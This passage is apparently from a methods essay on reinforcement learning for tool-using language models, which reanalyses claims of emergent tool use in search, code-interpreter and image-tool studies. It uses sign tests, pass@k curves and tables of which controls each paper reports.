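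Each control run takes about as much compute as the run it checks. Shao and colleagues' runs took about 24 hours on eight A100 processors, or 192 processor-hours, so three seeds would take 576. Waiting for real tool calls would make the runs longer. Stopping all the runs early would save compute but could hide a late effect. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began to benefit from random rewards only after 100 steps, so a control that ended at step 50 would not have shown the benefit.

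### What a flat result means

Suppose the original run raises the rate of code checks from 20% to 60%, while three runs with shuffled rewards end at 18%, 22% and 25%. The link between reward and correctness probably caused the rise, rather than the training procedure alone. This comparison is evidence about the cause of the change, but it doesn't show whether the behavior was new. The starting checkpoint already checked its answers in 20% of rollouts, so training reweighted an existing behavior, making it more frequent.

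The experimenter should also confirm that the control run changed the model. If the model's outputs are nearly the same as before training, the learning rate may have been too low or the run too short for any behavior to spread. A change in the length or variety of responses would show that training had changed the model even if the behavior rate stayed the same.

If the rate of checking also rises to 60% with shuffled rewards, the task reward may still have contributed, because either cause alone could produce the same rise. Separating them requires other evidence, such as whether the checks in the original run catch more real errors than those in the control. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the effects of the true and random rewards differed only after longer training, when the true reward began to reduce code use and the random reward continued to increase it.

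## A worked assessment: search agents on multi-hop questions

Zhai and colleagues' study of search agents is a good case to assess because it includes several of the right controls and reports enough detail to check its main claim. They gave the starting checkpoint the same tool and prompt as the trained models, sampled it many times, and recorded which problems each model solved. They concluded that RL "genuinely enlarges the capability boundary" on questions where one search has to build on the results of another.

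Training started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used 200 questions from HotPotQA, a dataset whose questions each draw on two Wikipedia paragraphs. The agent's only tool searches a collection of ten paragraphs and returns the one that best matches the keywords in the agent's query.

The RL run used GRPO for 1,000 updates. Each update used eight rollouts for each of two questions, for a total of 16,000 rollouts. An answer earned a reward only if it exactly matched the reference. For SFT, Zhai and colleagues built one expert trace for each of the same 200 questions, using annotations that show where the answer is. Each trace contains a search for the title of one relevant paragraph, then a search for the title of the other, and then the answer.

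They tested all three models on 100 problems in each of three categories:

- Mathematics problems from MATH-500, with no tool.
- Comparison questions, such as which of two magazines is older. These need two facts, but the agent can look them up in either order.
- Bridge questions, such as the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to learn the director's name before it can look up the nationality.

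The mathematics problems are a negative control, meaning a task that the training should not affect. Any difference on them indicates how much the counts can change through chance or general side effects of training.

### Attempts and searches

PASS@(k,T) is the probability that at least one of k rollouts succeeds when each may make at most T searches, whereas ordinary pass@k varies only the number of attempts. With T = 0, it is pass@k without a tool. It uses the same estimator as pass@k, with c as the number of correct rollouts at a given T. Zhai and colleagues drew 64 rollouts per problem at each of five values of T.

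The limit matters because more attempts cannot always replace more searches. Suppose a question asks for the nationality of a film's director, and the agent doesn't know who directed the film. One search can find the director's name, but the nationality is in another paragraph. With T = 1, the agent has to guess the nationality on every attempt, unless a query happens to find the second paragraph directly. With T = 2, it can put the name into its second query. A test at T = 1 could therefore miss an improvement in how the agent writes that query.

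The table shows the results on bridge questions. With 100 questions, each percentage at k = 64 is also the number of questions solved.

| Searches allowed (T) | Start, k = 1 | RL, k = 1 | SFT, k = 1 | Start, k = 64 | RL, k = 64 | SFT, k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 3% | 9% | 20% |
| 1 | 30.7% | 27.2% | 14.6% | 67% | 71% | 54% |
| 2 | 34.1% | 32.7% | 27.8% | 76% | 80% | 72% |
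| 3 | 35.9% | 33.0% | 26.8% | 76% | 78% | 75% |
| 5 | 36.3% | 33.5% | 27.4% | 77% | 81% | 73% |

The main claim depends on the last row. Within 64 attempts, the starting checkpoint solved 77 questions, the RL-trained model 81 and the SFT model 73. On a single attempt, the RL-trained model was slightly less accurate than the starting checkpoint.

The other rows cast doubt on the idea that RL helped mainly with sequential searching. The starting checkpoint solved 67 questions with one search, probably because a single query can often find the right paragraph among ten. The RL-trained model was also four questions ahead at T = 1, where no query can depend on an earlier result. The lead may come from different questions at each limit, but nothing in the totals suggests that it requires a second search.

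### A sign test on discordant problems

Of the 100 bridge questions, both the starting checkpoint and the RL-trained model solved 76 and neither solved 18. Only the six discordant questions can show which model solves more. If training made no difference, each would be equally likely to favor either model, like a coin toss. An exact sign test calculates how often coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. For m discordant problems, of which the larger share a favors one model,

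p = 2 · [C(m, a) + C(m, a + 1) + … + C(m, m)] / 2^m

with p set to 1 for an even split. The RL-trained model alone solved five of the six and the starting checkpoint alone solved one, so p = 2 × (6 + 1) / 64, or about 0.22. Chance would produce a split this uneven more than a fifth of the time. With only six discordant problems, even five to one cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

| Category | Trained model | Solved only after training | Solved only before training | p |
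|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | RL | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | SFT | 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Comparison | RL | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Comparison | SFT | 5 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Bridge | RL | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Bridge | SFT | 3 | 7 | 0.34 |

RL's gains and losses in mathematics, the negative control, were equal, which is reassuring. But the most uneven split in the table is also in mathematics. After SFT on search traces, which contain no mathematics, the model solved five problems it had previously missed and lost none. Whether this was luck or a side effect of training, a net gain larger than RL's gain of four on bridge questions can evidently arise without any relevant training.

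The mathematics result is not a replication of Yue and colleagues' finding that RL does not enlarge the boundary in text-only reasoning, although Zhai and colleagues interpret it as one. Yue and colleagues tested models on the kind of task the models had been trained on. Training a model on search questions could leave its mathematical ability unchanged even if RL on mathematics would have expanded what it could solve.

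Combining the two search categories gives 10 gains and 2 losses, which lowers p to about 0.04. But Zhai and colleagues did not plan to pool them, and the pooled result cannot support their claim that the expansion is specific to bridge questions. Comparison questions are also a poor measure of search ability. Many have only two plausible answers, so an agent that guessed 64 times would almost certainly be right at least once. Without searching, however, the starting checkpoint solved only 6 comparison questions, while the RL-trained model solved 24 and the SFT model solved 67. The starting checkpoint must usually have given no answer, or one that the grader rejected. Some of RL's gain in this category may therefore come from learning to finish with an acceptable answer.

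The comparison between RL and SFT is stronger. On bridge questions, the RL-trained model solved nine problems that the SFT model missed, and the SFT model solved one that the RL-trained model missed (p ≈ 0.02). This is evidence that the two trained models differ, but half of the eight-question gap exists because the SFT model scored below the starting checkpoint. The result also depends on the search limit. At T = 3, the RL-trained model solved 78 questions, only three more than the SFT model.

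Zhai and colleagues instead support their counts with bootstrap intervals, calculated by simulating new rollouts at each problem's observed success rate. The interval for questions gained through RL is 2 to 8, and they take its distance from zero as evidence of a real expansion. But a count of gains cannot be negative, and a few gains appear by chance in almost any comparison. The interval for mathematics is also above zero, at 1 to 6, even though RL made no net difference there. The simulation also never produces a success on a problem that had none in its 64 observed rollouts, although the true success rate could be as high as 4.6%.

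### How stable the four-question lead is

The RL-trained model's four-question lead depends on the choice of checkpoint. After 850 of the 1,000 updates, the model solved 78 bridge questions, one more than the starting checkpoint. It gained another three over the last 150 updates, although training rewards showed no upward trend. A second RL run, which added a bonus for finding paragraphs that other rollouts had not retrieved, stopped at update 700 because of a hardware conflict. Its model also solved 78 questions, including four that the starting checkpoint had missed, but it missed three that the starting checkpoint had solved. The second run is not a proper repeat of the first because its reward and length differed, but its result suggests that a four-question lead is well within the variation between checkpoints.

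Zhai and colleagues emphasize that the gap widens as the number of attempts grows. It widens at T = 5, from 1.5 points at k = 16 to 4 points at k = 64, but narrows at T = 3, from 3.5 points to 2. Even a consistently widening gap would be compatible with reweighting, as the earlier comparisons at high k show.

Greater variety in the RL-trained model's outputs could also explain the result. On bridge questions, it produced an average of 45.5 distinct query sequences in 64 rollouts, compared with 40.1 for the starting checkpoint. More variety tends to make a single attempt less reliable and many attempts more productive, and both changes occurred here. Zhai and colleagues tested every model at a temperature of 0.7 and list a temperature sweep among their most important next steps, because RL might have reduced variety. Variety rose instead, but the sweep still matters because raising the starting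 checkpoint's temperature might produce the same changes without training.

The search limit affected first attempts on comparison questions even more. Zhai and colleagues prove that PASS@(k,T) cannot fall as the limit T rises, because a rollout that succeeds with two searches would also count under a limit of five. But they drew new rollouts for each limit, and an agent can behave differently when it has more searches available. The starting checkpoint's first-attempt accuracy fell from 31.6% at T = 2 to 18.6% at T = 5, while the RL-trained model's fell only from 29.9% to 27.8%. RL therefore appears to add about 9 points at T = 5, but it subtracts about 2 when each model is measured at its best limit. Training mostly seems to have prevented extra searches from doing harm, much as it did for Ma and colleagues' image tool.

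### What the mechanism tests can establish

Zhai and colleagues also tried to find out what RL had changed, and they used three methods.

They first scored 200 successful RL traces under the starting checkpoint. The search queries had a perplexity of 2.07 and the reasoning 3.08, so they concluded that the novelty was in how the agent reasoned about what it found. But queries often repeat names from the question or a retrieved paragraph, which makes them easier to predict than reasoning, whichever model writes them. In successful SFT traces, the perplexities were 2.73 for queries and 3.93 for reasoning. Reasoning perplexity is therefore about 1.4 times query perplexity after SFT and 1.5 times after RL, so the gap probably comes more from the difference between the two kinds of text than from RL. Scoring the starting checkpoint's own traces would have settled this.

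The diversity measurements are more informative about SFT. The SFT model produced only 14.7 distinct query sequences per question, as one would expect after training on traces that all follow the same template. For RL, Zhai and colleagues report that 83.9% of the model's sequences never appeared in the starting checkpoint's rollouts for the same question. This is weak evidence of new behavior, because a different wording counts as a different sequence. The figure also needs a baseline from a second batch of the starting checkpoint's rollouts, which is missing. That batch would also contain many sequences absent from the first, because on average at least 16 of the 40 sequences in the first batch occurred only once.

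The final method swapped search plans between models. For each question a model had solved, Zhai and colleagues took the queries and results from that model's first successful rollout, removed the reasoning, and asked one of the models for an answer.

| Source of the searches | Model that answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Starting checkpoint | 10 of 77 |
| Starting checkpoint | RL-trained | 11 of 77 |
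| RL-trained | Starting checkpoint | 12 of 81 |
| RL-trained | RL-trained | 12 of 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that both searching and reasoning contributed, with searching slightly more important, but differences of one or two answers cannot support this conclusion. They also credit RL's searches with raising the number of reachable problems from 77 to 81, but those are the numbers of questions that each model had already solved. All the accuracies are low, even though every set of searches had previously led to a correct answer, so the new prompt may have prevented the models from using the results well.

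A better swap would let the second model continue the task from where the first one stopped. Liu and Qian (2026) did this in *Reach or Solve?*, using SFT and RL checkpoints in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They replayed one model's actions until the agent was exactly two actions from success, then let each model continue from an identical copy of that state. In rooms that the models had not seen, the RL model reached such a state in 82.5% of rollouts and the SFT model in 13.3%. Starting from the same 115 states, the RL model completed the task in 95.7% of cases and the SFT model in 56.5%. The RL model succeeded from every state where the SFT model did, and from 45 others. These results show that RL improved both reaching these states and finishing from them, but not whether either improvement involved a new behavior.

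For a search agent, the natural place to switch models is just after the first result. The experimenter could give both models the same question, first query and retrieved paragraph, then compare their next queries. Swapping the model used for a single component can also reveal large effects. In *KARL* (2026), researchers at Databricks trained a search agent that summarizes its own history when it gets too long. Using the trained model instead of the untrained one to write the summaries raised the score on a difficult search benchmark by 10 or 11 points, depending on which model searched. Using the trained model to search raised it by only 2 or 3 points.

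### Newly solved problems without new strategies

Zhai and colleagues' explanation seems to conflict with their headline claim. They write that RL shifts probability among the starting checkpoint's existing strategies "without meaningfully enlarging the underlying strategy set", yet they describe the newly solved problems as outside that checkpoint's capability "at any sampling budget".

The first statement is compatible with a larger capability boundary. The boundary counts problems solved within a fixed number of attempts, and a question can be added to that count when an existing strategy succeeds more often. But the starting checkpoint would then also solve the question given enough attempts, so if reweighting is the explanation, the claim about any sampling budget must be false.

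Zhai and colleagues examined the five questions that only the RL-trained model solved, and their reading suggests that RL changed what the agent did after its first search. The two models' first queries were nearly identical. In the starting checkpoint's rollouts, the first search found the name the agent needed, but the agent then reworded its first question, wrote too narrow a query, or picked the wrong name. The RL-trained model's successful rollouts copied the right name directly.

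A simple script can count that behavior by checking whether the second query contains a name that appears in the first retrieved paragraph but not in the question. Running it on all the saved rollouts for bridge questions would give the rate of the behavior before and after training. The claim about behavior needs this count, because the five questions only show where the change might be.

### The missing controls

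The study has no text-only RL run, so its results cannot separate the effect of practice with searching from the effect of practice with answering. Removing the search tool during training would not work well as a control because the starting checkpoint answers only 1% to 2% of search questions correctly without it. At most about one in ten groups of eight rollouts would contain a success for GRPO to reinforce. A more useful control would put all ten paragraphs in the prompt and reward correct answers. If that model did as well as the search-trained model when given the search tool, the gain would not require practice with searching.

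Zhai and colleagues say that their comparison with SFT isolates self-directed exploration as the cause of the expansion. Both runs used the same questions, but SFT made three passes through 200 expert traces written from a template, while RL learned from 16,000 varied rollouts. The expert traces also never show an agent recovering from a bad search. A fairer comparison would run SFT on the starting checkpoint's own correct traces. Sampling 80 rollouts per training question would match RL's total and, at the success rate of about 20% recorded early in training, yield roughly 3,200 correct traces.

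More rollouts would show whether the starting checkpoint can solve any of the five questions it appeared to miss. A model that solves a question 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts. Drawing 1,024 new rollouts from both models on all six discordant questions would take about 12,300 rollouts, fewer than the 32,000 that Zhai and colleagues drew for each model in each search category. It would also help to resample the 18 questions that neither model solved, since the starting checkpoint may have narrowly missed some of them.

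Resampling the same questions cannot show whether the lead would hold on other questions. If discordant questions stayed as common, 300 bridge questions would produce about 18 of them, and a true five-to-one advantage would reach significance about 80% of the time. At a single search limit, this would take 19,200 rollouts per model. Repeating the training takes more compute, about 55 hours on one processor per run, but it is the only way to tell whether RL usually produces this result or one checkpoint happened to do well.

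At most, the data show that one RL-trained model, with up to five searches, solved more bridge questions within 64 attempts than a model trained on template-written traces. Its lead over the starting checkpoint is suggestive but could easily be due to chance, and the study does not establish that it learned a new way to search.

### Evidence from other agents

Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the search experiment. The closest follow-up is by Zhu and colleagues, who used PASS@(k,T) to test agents on writing programs, calling functions, querying databases and navigating a grid. The RL-trained models outperformed their starting checkpoints at every k up to 128. The result held for three RL algorithms and on a benchmark of command-line tasks. This is much broader evidence that RL can help agents solve more problems within a realistic number of attempts, but none of the tasks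 involved searching for information.

Zhu and colleagues' results depended much more on the interaction limit than Zhai and colleagues' did. On a programming task where an agent can revise its code after seeing test results, RL raised an 8-billion-parameter model's pass@8 from 56.8% to 66.5% with the full number of turns. With a quarter of the turns, RL lowered it from 42.8% to 31.5%. When Zhu and colleagues varied the limit during training, the model reached 45.5% with a quarter of the turns, so the loss came from training with a fixed limit rather than from RL itself. Testing at only one limit could have shown either a large gain or a large loss.

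Their curves still don't show whether the starting checkpoints lacked anything. They trained at a temperature of 1.0 with no top-p cutoff but tested at 0.6 with a cutoff of 0.9, so RL could have reinforced actions that the starting checkpoint took under the training settings but almost never took in the test. The curves are also averages, so they don't show how many problems each model started or stopped solving.

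*KARL* reports a larger improvement on search, but with fewer attempts. On a task that requires biomedical reports based on several sources, the trained model's best score in two attempts exceeded the untrained model's best in 16. *KARL* interprets this as solving problems that the untrained model could not. But the scores are averages that give partial credit, and 16 attempts are too few to establish that a model cannot solve a problem. In a separate set of search questions, 37.2% of the questions that the untrained model had failed in all 16 attempts became partly solvable after training. This figure also needs a baseline from a second batch of attempts by the untrained model.

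## Which controls published claims report and which they omit

Few papers on RL with tools report as many controls as Zhai and colleagues' search study. Eight papers, including theirs and four others from 2026, show which controls researchers tend to include and which they omit. The eight are not a representative sample, so they can't show how common each omission is in the field.

Three of the papers trained models to do mathematics with a tool. *ToRL* gave base models a Python interpreter, and Xu and Wang gave a fine-tuned model a calculator. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on solutions that included code, then trained it by RL with an interpreter. Zhai and colleagues' paper is the only one about search.

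The other four papers are about models that work with images. *SpaceTools* (Chen, Uy and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to answer spatial questions and control a robot arm, using tools that point at objects, estimate depth and plan a grasp. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) used tools that zoom, rotate, flip and draw on an image. *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) and *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describe RL runs in which models stopped using a tool they already knew, and don't claim that a tool-use behavior emerged.

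The table records whether each paper's main text reports each of six controls. For the behavior count, "partly reported" usually means the researchers tracked how often the model called its tool but did not count the finer behavior they describe, such as repairing faulty code. For the altered reward, it means they tried a different reward that still carried information about the answer or the tool calls. Researchers may have run a control marked "not reported", because they often leave experiments out of a paper or put them in an appendix.

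| Paper | Starting checkpoint with the same tool | Behavior counted before RL | Pass@k for both models | SFT control | RL without the tool | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL | Not reported | Partly reported | Not reported | Not reported | Reported | Partly reported |
| ReTool | Reported | Partly reported | Not reported | Reported | Reported | Not reported |
| SpaceTools | Reported | Not reported | Not reported | Reported | Reported | Partly reported |
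| Zhai and colleagues | Reported | Partly reported | Reported, up to k = 64 | Reported | Not reported | Partly reported |
| Dong and colleagues | Partly reported | Partly reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Partly reported |
| Kim and colleagues | Reported | Reported | Not reported | Not reported | Reported | Partly reported |
| Shao, Yang and colleagues | Reported | Partly reported | Not reported | Reported | Partly reported | Not reported |
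| Xu and Wang | Reported | Reported | Reported, up to k = 16 | Reported | Reported | Not reported |

Most of these papers test whether training with a tool produces a more accurate model than a simpler method does. Six report the starting checkpoint's accuracy with the tool, and five include an RL run without the tool. Far fewer test whether the behavior is new. Only two fully report how many times the behavior appeared before RL, only two report pass@k for both the starting checkpoint and the RL-trained model, and none uses a random, shuffled or format-only reward.

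### What the evidence for each claim supports

Six of the papers claim that RL created or improved tool use. None has enough evidence to show emergence in the strongest sense, which requires that the starting checkpoint lacked the behavior.

| Paper | Claim | Strongest sense supported | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL | Behaviors "emerge without explicit instruction" | More frequent and more reliable | The model wrote code more often, and more of the code ran |
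| ReTool | An "emergent ability to self-correct non-executable code" | More frequent, for code use in general | Code use rose, but the paper shows only one repair |
| SpaceTools | The model "has learned corrective behaviors" | More useful, by a small margin | Accuracy rose slightly in the final RL stage |
| Zhai and colleagues | RL "genuinely enlarges the capability boundary" | Newly solvable problems, but only suggestively | The four-question lead could be due to chance |
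| Dong and colleagues | Behaviors "emerge purely from our tool-supervision signals" | More frequent | A first stage of RL rewarded accurate tool calls |
| Xu and Wang | RL "encourages more effective tool use" | More frequent | Calls per rollout rose along with accuracy |

An example in a paper may not come from the run that produced the main result. ToRL's default setting allowed one tool call per response, so a model could not see an error message and then run a corrected program. ToRL's example of such a correction apparently comes from a run with a higher limit.

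Dong and colleagues rewarded tool use directly, so the word "emerge" fits their paper least well. In the first of two RL stages, they prompted the model to zoom in on named objects, turn an image upright or draw reference lines, and rewarded it according to how accurately it did so. The second stage rewarded correct answers and proper formatting, with no bonus for tool calls. The model still made about three to five calls per question in this stage, while a model trained only on the second stage's reward made about one. The two runs used the same data and prompts, so the difference is good evidence that the first stage caused the additional calls.

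The extra calls helped on some tasks much more than others. On documents that Dong and colleagues had rotated or flipped, the two-stage model scored 77.3 and the answer-reward model 62.6. But the answer-reward model scored slightly higher on three of the 11 measures in that comparison. The trained model combined different tools in 82% to 99% of cases, depending on the type of task. A reader can't tell how much of this behavior is new without the untrained model's rate in the same harness.

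### What the missing counts could change

Feng and colleagues have strong evidence that RL with an interpreter improved accuracy. On AIME 2024, the original model scored 26.7%, their SFT checkpoint scored 40.9% with the interpreter, and 400 steps of RL raised this to 67.0%. A version trained with text-only SFT and RL reached only 40.0% after 1,080 steps of RL. On AIME 2025, the model trained with the interpreter led the text-only version by a smaller margin, 49.3% to 36.7%.

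Feng and colleagues give one example as evidence of self-correction. The model wrote a program that called a function it had defined in an earlier block, the interpreter returned an error, and the model rewrote the program with the function included. They call this emergent because their SFT data contained no explicit training in correcting code. But the behavior may have carried over from text reasoning. In a sample of text reasoning from before RL, which they print for another purpose, the model stops partway through a problem, rejects its own equations and recomputes them.

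The missing figure is the share of failed programs that the SFT checkpoint repairs, meaning that it follows them with a working one. The number of repairs would not be enough, because the model ran far more code after RL. The number of correct programs in the test rose from about 1,000 to 5,000. Suppose one program in ten fails and the model repairs half of the failures, both before and after RL. Running five times as many programs would then produce five times as many repairs, although the model would be no more likely to repair any given failure. If the SFT checkpoint instead repaired none of several hundred failures, the claim that RL created the behavior would be much stronger, though the accuracy gain would be the same in either case.

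In some papers, SFT is an obvious possible source of the behavior. In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 144 reasoning and planning tasks and describe checking answers with code as "an emergent behavior rarely observed before training". The word "rarely" suggests that training reweighted a behavior the models already had. In their example, the model solves a block-stacking puzzle by writing a search program, switches to a faster search method when the first times out, and then writes another program to check the moves.

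Before RL, Chen, Liu and colleagues trained their models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 6,500 traces from GPT-4o. They included more traces in which GPT-4o switched between text and code or refined its code, and these could easily contain answer checks too. Accuracy on the test tasks improved by 34.1 percentage points in total, of which RL added an average of 9.3, so most of the improvement probably came from SFT. If the SFT checkpoint already checked its answers about as often as the final model, this behavior would have come from SFT or from the original model.

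SpaceTools is a more complicated case because its training used RL twice. Chen, Uy and colleagues first trained a model by RL to use a single pointing tool. They then fine-tuned the original model on 2,000 of the pointing model's solutions and 6,000 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had access to all the tools. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned model by RL with all the tools.

| Training | Average score on three tests |
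|---|---|
| SFT on Claude's solutions | 39.2% |
| SFT on Claude's solutions, then RL | 41.7% |
| SFT on both sets of solutions | 51.0% |
| SFT on both sets of solutions, then RL | 52.5% |

The final RL stage added only 1.5 points, or 2.5 without the pointing model's solutions, while including those solutions added about 11. The first RL run therefore mattered a great deal, but the final model learned from it by imitation.

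The corrective behaviors that Chen, Uy and colleagues describe include estimating an answer directly when a tool fails and switching to a second pointing tool when the first gives an uncertain result. Claude's solutions, which they kept if the answer was right, could have shown this switch, unlike those of the pointing model, which had only one tool. A script could search the 6,000 solutions for calls to both pointing tools on the same object, then count the same pattern in rollouts from the SFT checkpoint. If the rate were already high there, the final RL stage would not have created the behavior. That seems quite possible, given how little that stage changed the scores.

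### When accuracy rises and tool use disappears

When a model scores higher after RL with a tool, the tool may have contributed little to the gain. Kim and colleagues started from Mini-o3, a model other researchers had already trained to zoom in on images. They trained it further on 1,200 questions about spatial relations, such as which of two objects is higher, and tested it on 5,250 multiple-choice questions of the same kind.

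| Training | Accuracy | Rollouts with zooming at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 54.5% | About 20% |
| RL with an answer reward | 59.2% | About 2% |
| RL with zooming banned | 58.1% | 0% |
| RL with a bonus for zooming | 59.9% | 100% |
| RL that encourages varied outputs | 62.9% | About 3% |
| The same, with zooming banned | 57.8% | 0% |

With the ordinary answer reward, accuracy rose by 4.7 points while the model almost stopped zooming. A paper that reported only accuracy could have presented this as progress in tool use. The run with zooming banned reached nearly the same score, so most of the improvement did not require the tool. Rewarding the model for zooming raised tool use to 100% but added less than a point of accuracy.

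Kim and colleagues conclude that tools act as scaffolding, meaning that early tool use gives the model varied experience that still helps after it stops calling the tool. The 1.1-point difference between allowing and banning the tool in ordinary RL is weak evidence for this, since a second pair of runs could easily differ by that much. The last two rows are better evidence. When training encouraged varied outputs, the model that could zoom ended 5.1 points ahead of the one that couldn't, even though it rarely zoomed by then. If this holds up, an RL run can benefit from a tool without producing a tool-use behavior.

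Shao, Yang and colleagues found a more complete collapse in a model that could crop images. It had stopped calling the tool by step 300 and still made no calls at step 800. They also trained a version that could request a crop but received only a text notice that the harness had skipped the image. After RL, that version still had an average tool-call rate of 75%. They caution that they used one starting model and one random seed, and that other researchers have kept tool use stable with a larger set of SFT examples.

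The version without images also provides a control that the other papers lack. After SFT, it averaged 71.2% on six benchmarks, while the version that received the cropped images averaged 69.8%. The model's tool calls are therefore not evidence that it used what the tool returned. Shao, Yang and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from writing down where to look and what to look for. An experimenter could run a similar test with an interpreter or a search engine by withholding its output throughout training. If accuracy stayed the same, the model would be benefiting from writing the code or query rather than from the result.

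Their measured gains depend heavily on the baseline. The untrained model averaged 60.8% on the six benchmarks in the tool harness but 73.9% when it answered directly. After SFT, both versions scored about 9 or 10 points above the first figure but below the second. On V\*, a test of finding small details in images, the version without images reached 81.7% after RL. This is 19 points above the untrained model's score in the tool harness, but only one point above its score when answering directly.

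### Why researchers leave controls out

The most obvious reason for omitting controls is the computing time they require. Chen, Liu and colleagues' RL training took about 1,845 GPU-hours, even after they moved code execution to separate processors. Three repeats with shuffled rewards would add more than 5,500. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) say in *CoRT* that they lacked the computing resources to train their 32-billion-parameter models by RL even once, so they used RL only on models with 1.5 billion parameters. It would be unreasonable to expect researchers in this position to run every control.

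But controls can take little compute for small models. Xu and Wang ran all their RL experiments on one H100 processor, and a hundred steps took 9.2 hours with the calculator and 5.7 hours without it. The control without the calculator also showed that RL made the model much more accurate but did not make the calculator more useful to it. RL raised first-attempt accuracy from 26.4% to 50.6% without the calculator and from 35.8% to 56.6% with it, so the calculator added 9.4 points before RL and 6.0 points after, an interaction of −3.4 points.

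Many researchers, including Feng and colleagues and Chen, Uy and colleagues, set out to build models that solve more problems. Comparing their models with earlier systems is the right test of that, whether or not any behavior is new. But the comparison doesn't justify calling a behavior emergent. A researcher who hasn't measured how often the model repaired its code before reinforcement learning can still report, as an interesting result, that the trained model does so.

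A third reason is that some untrained models cannot operate the tools. Chen, Uy and colleagues gave their untrained model the same robot tools as the trained one, but it failed all 27 trials. Its rate of corrective behavior in those trials would probably have been near zero, but only because it could not complete the task. In such cases, the sensible baseline is the SFT checkpoint, which can already use the tool format.

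These reasons don't cover the controls that require no extra training:

- **Counting the behavior at step 0.** Any RL run produces rollouts from the starting checkpoint in its first step, so the researchers only need to save them and run a detection script.
- **Searching the SFT data.** Researchers who fine-tune a model before RL already have the examples and can search them for the behavior.
- **Testing the starting checkpoint with the tool.** This takes one more evaluation in a harness that already exists.
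- **Trying a better prompt.** Li, Tang and colleagues inserted one sentence at the start of a model's reasoning, suggesting that it solve the problem with several pieces of Python code. On 100 problems, the share of responses with code rose from 50% to 90%. That is a larger rise than many RL runs produce.
- **Calculating pass@k.** Feng and colleagues sampled each AIME problem 32 times to get a stable average. The same samples from the SFT checkpoint and the final model would give pass@k up to k = 32 at no further cost.

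Sampling at higher k takes much less compute than training. Drawing 256 rollouts on each of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and 2025 takes 15,360 rollouts per model, about as many as ToRL samples in eight training steps. But it is not worthwhile on every test. Kim and colleagues drew eight answers per question, but on a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing would be right at least once in eight attempts 90% of the time. They also reported the rate of tool use before and after RL, which was more useful for their claim.
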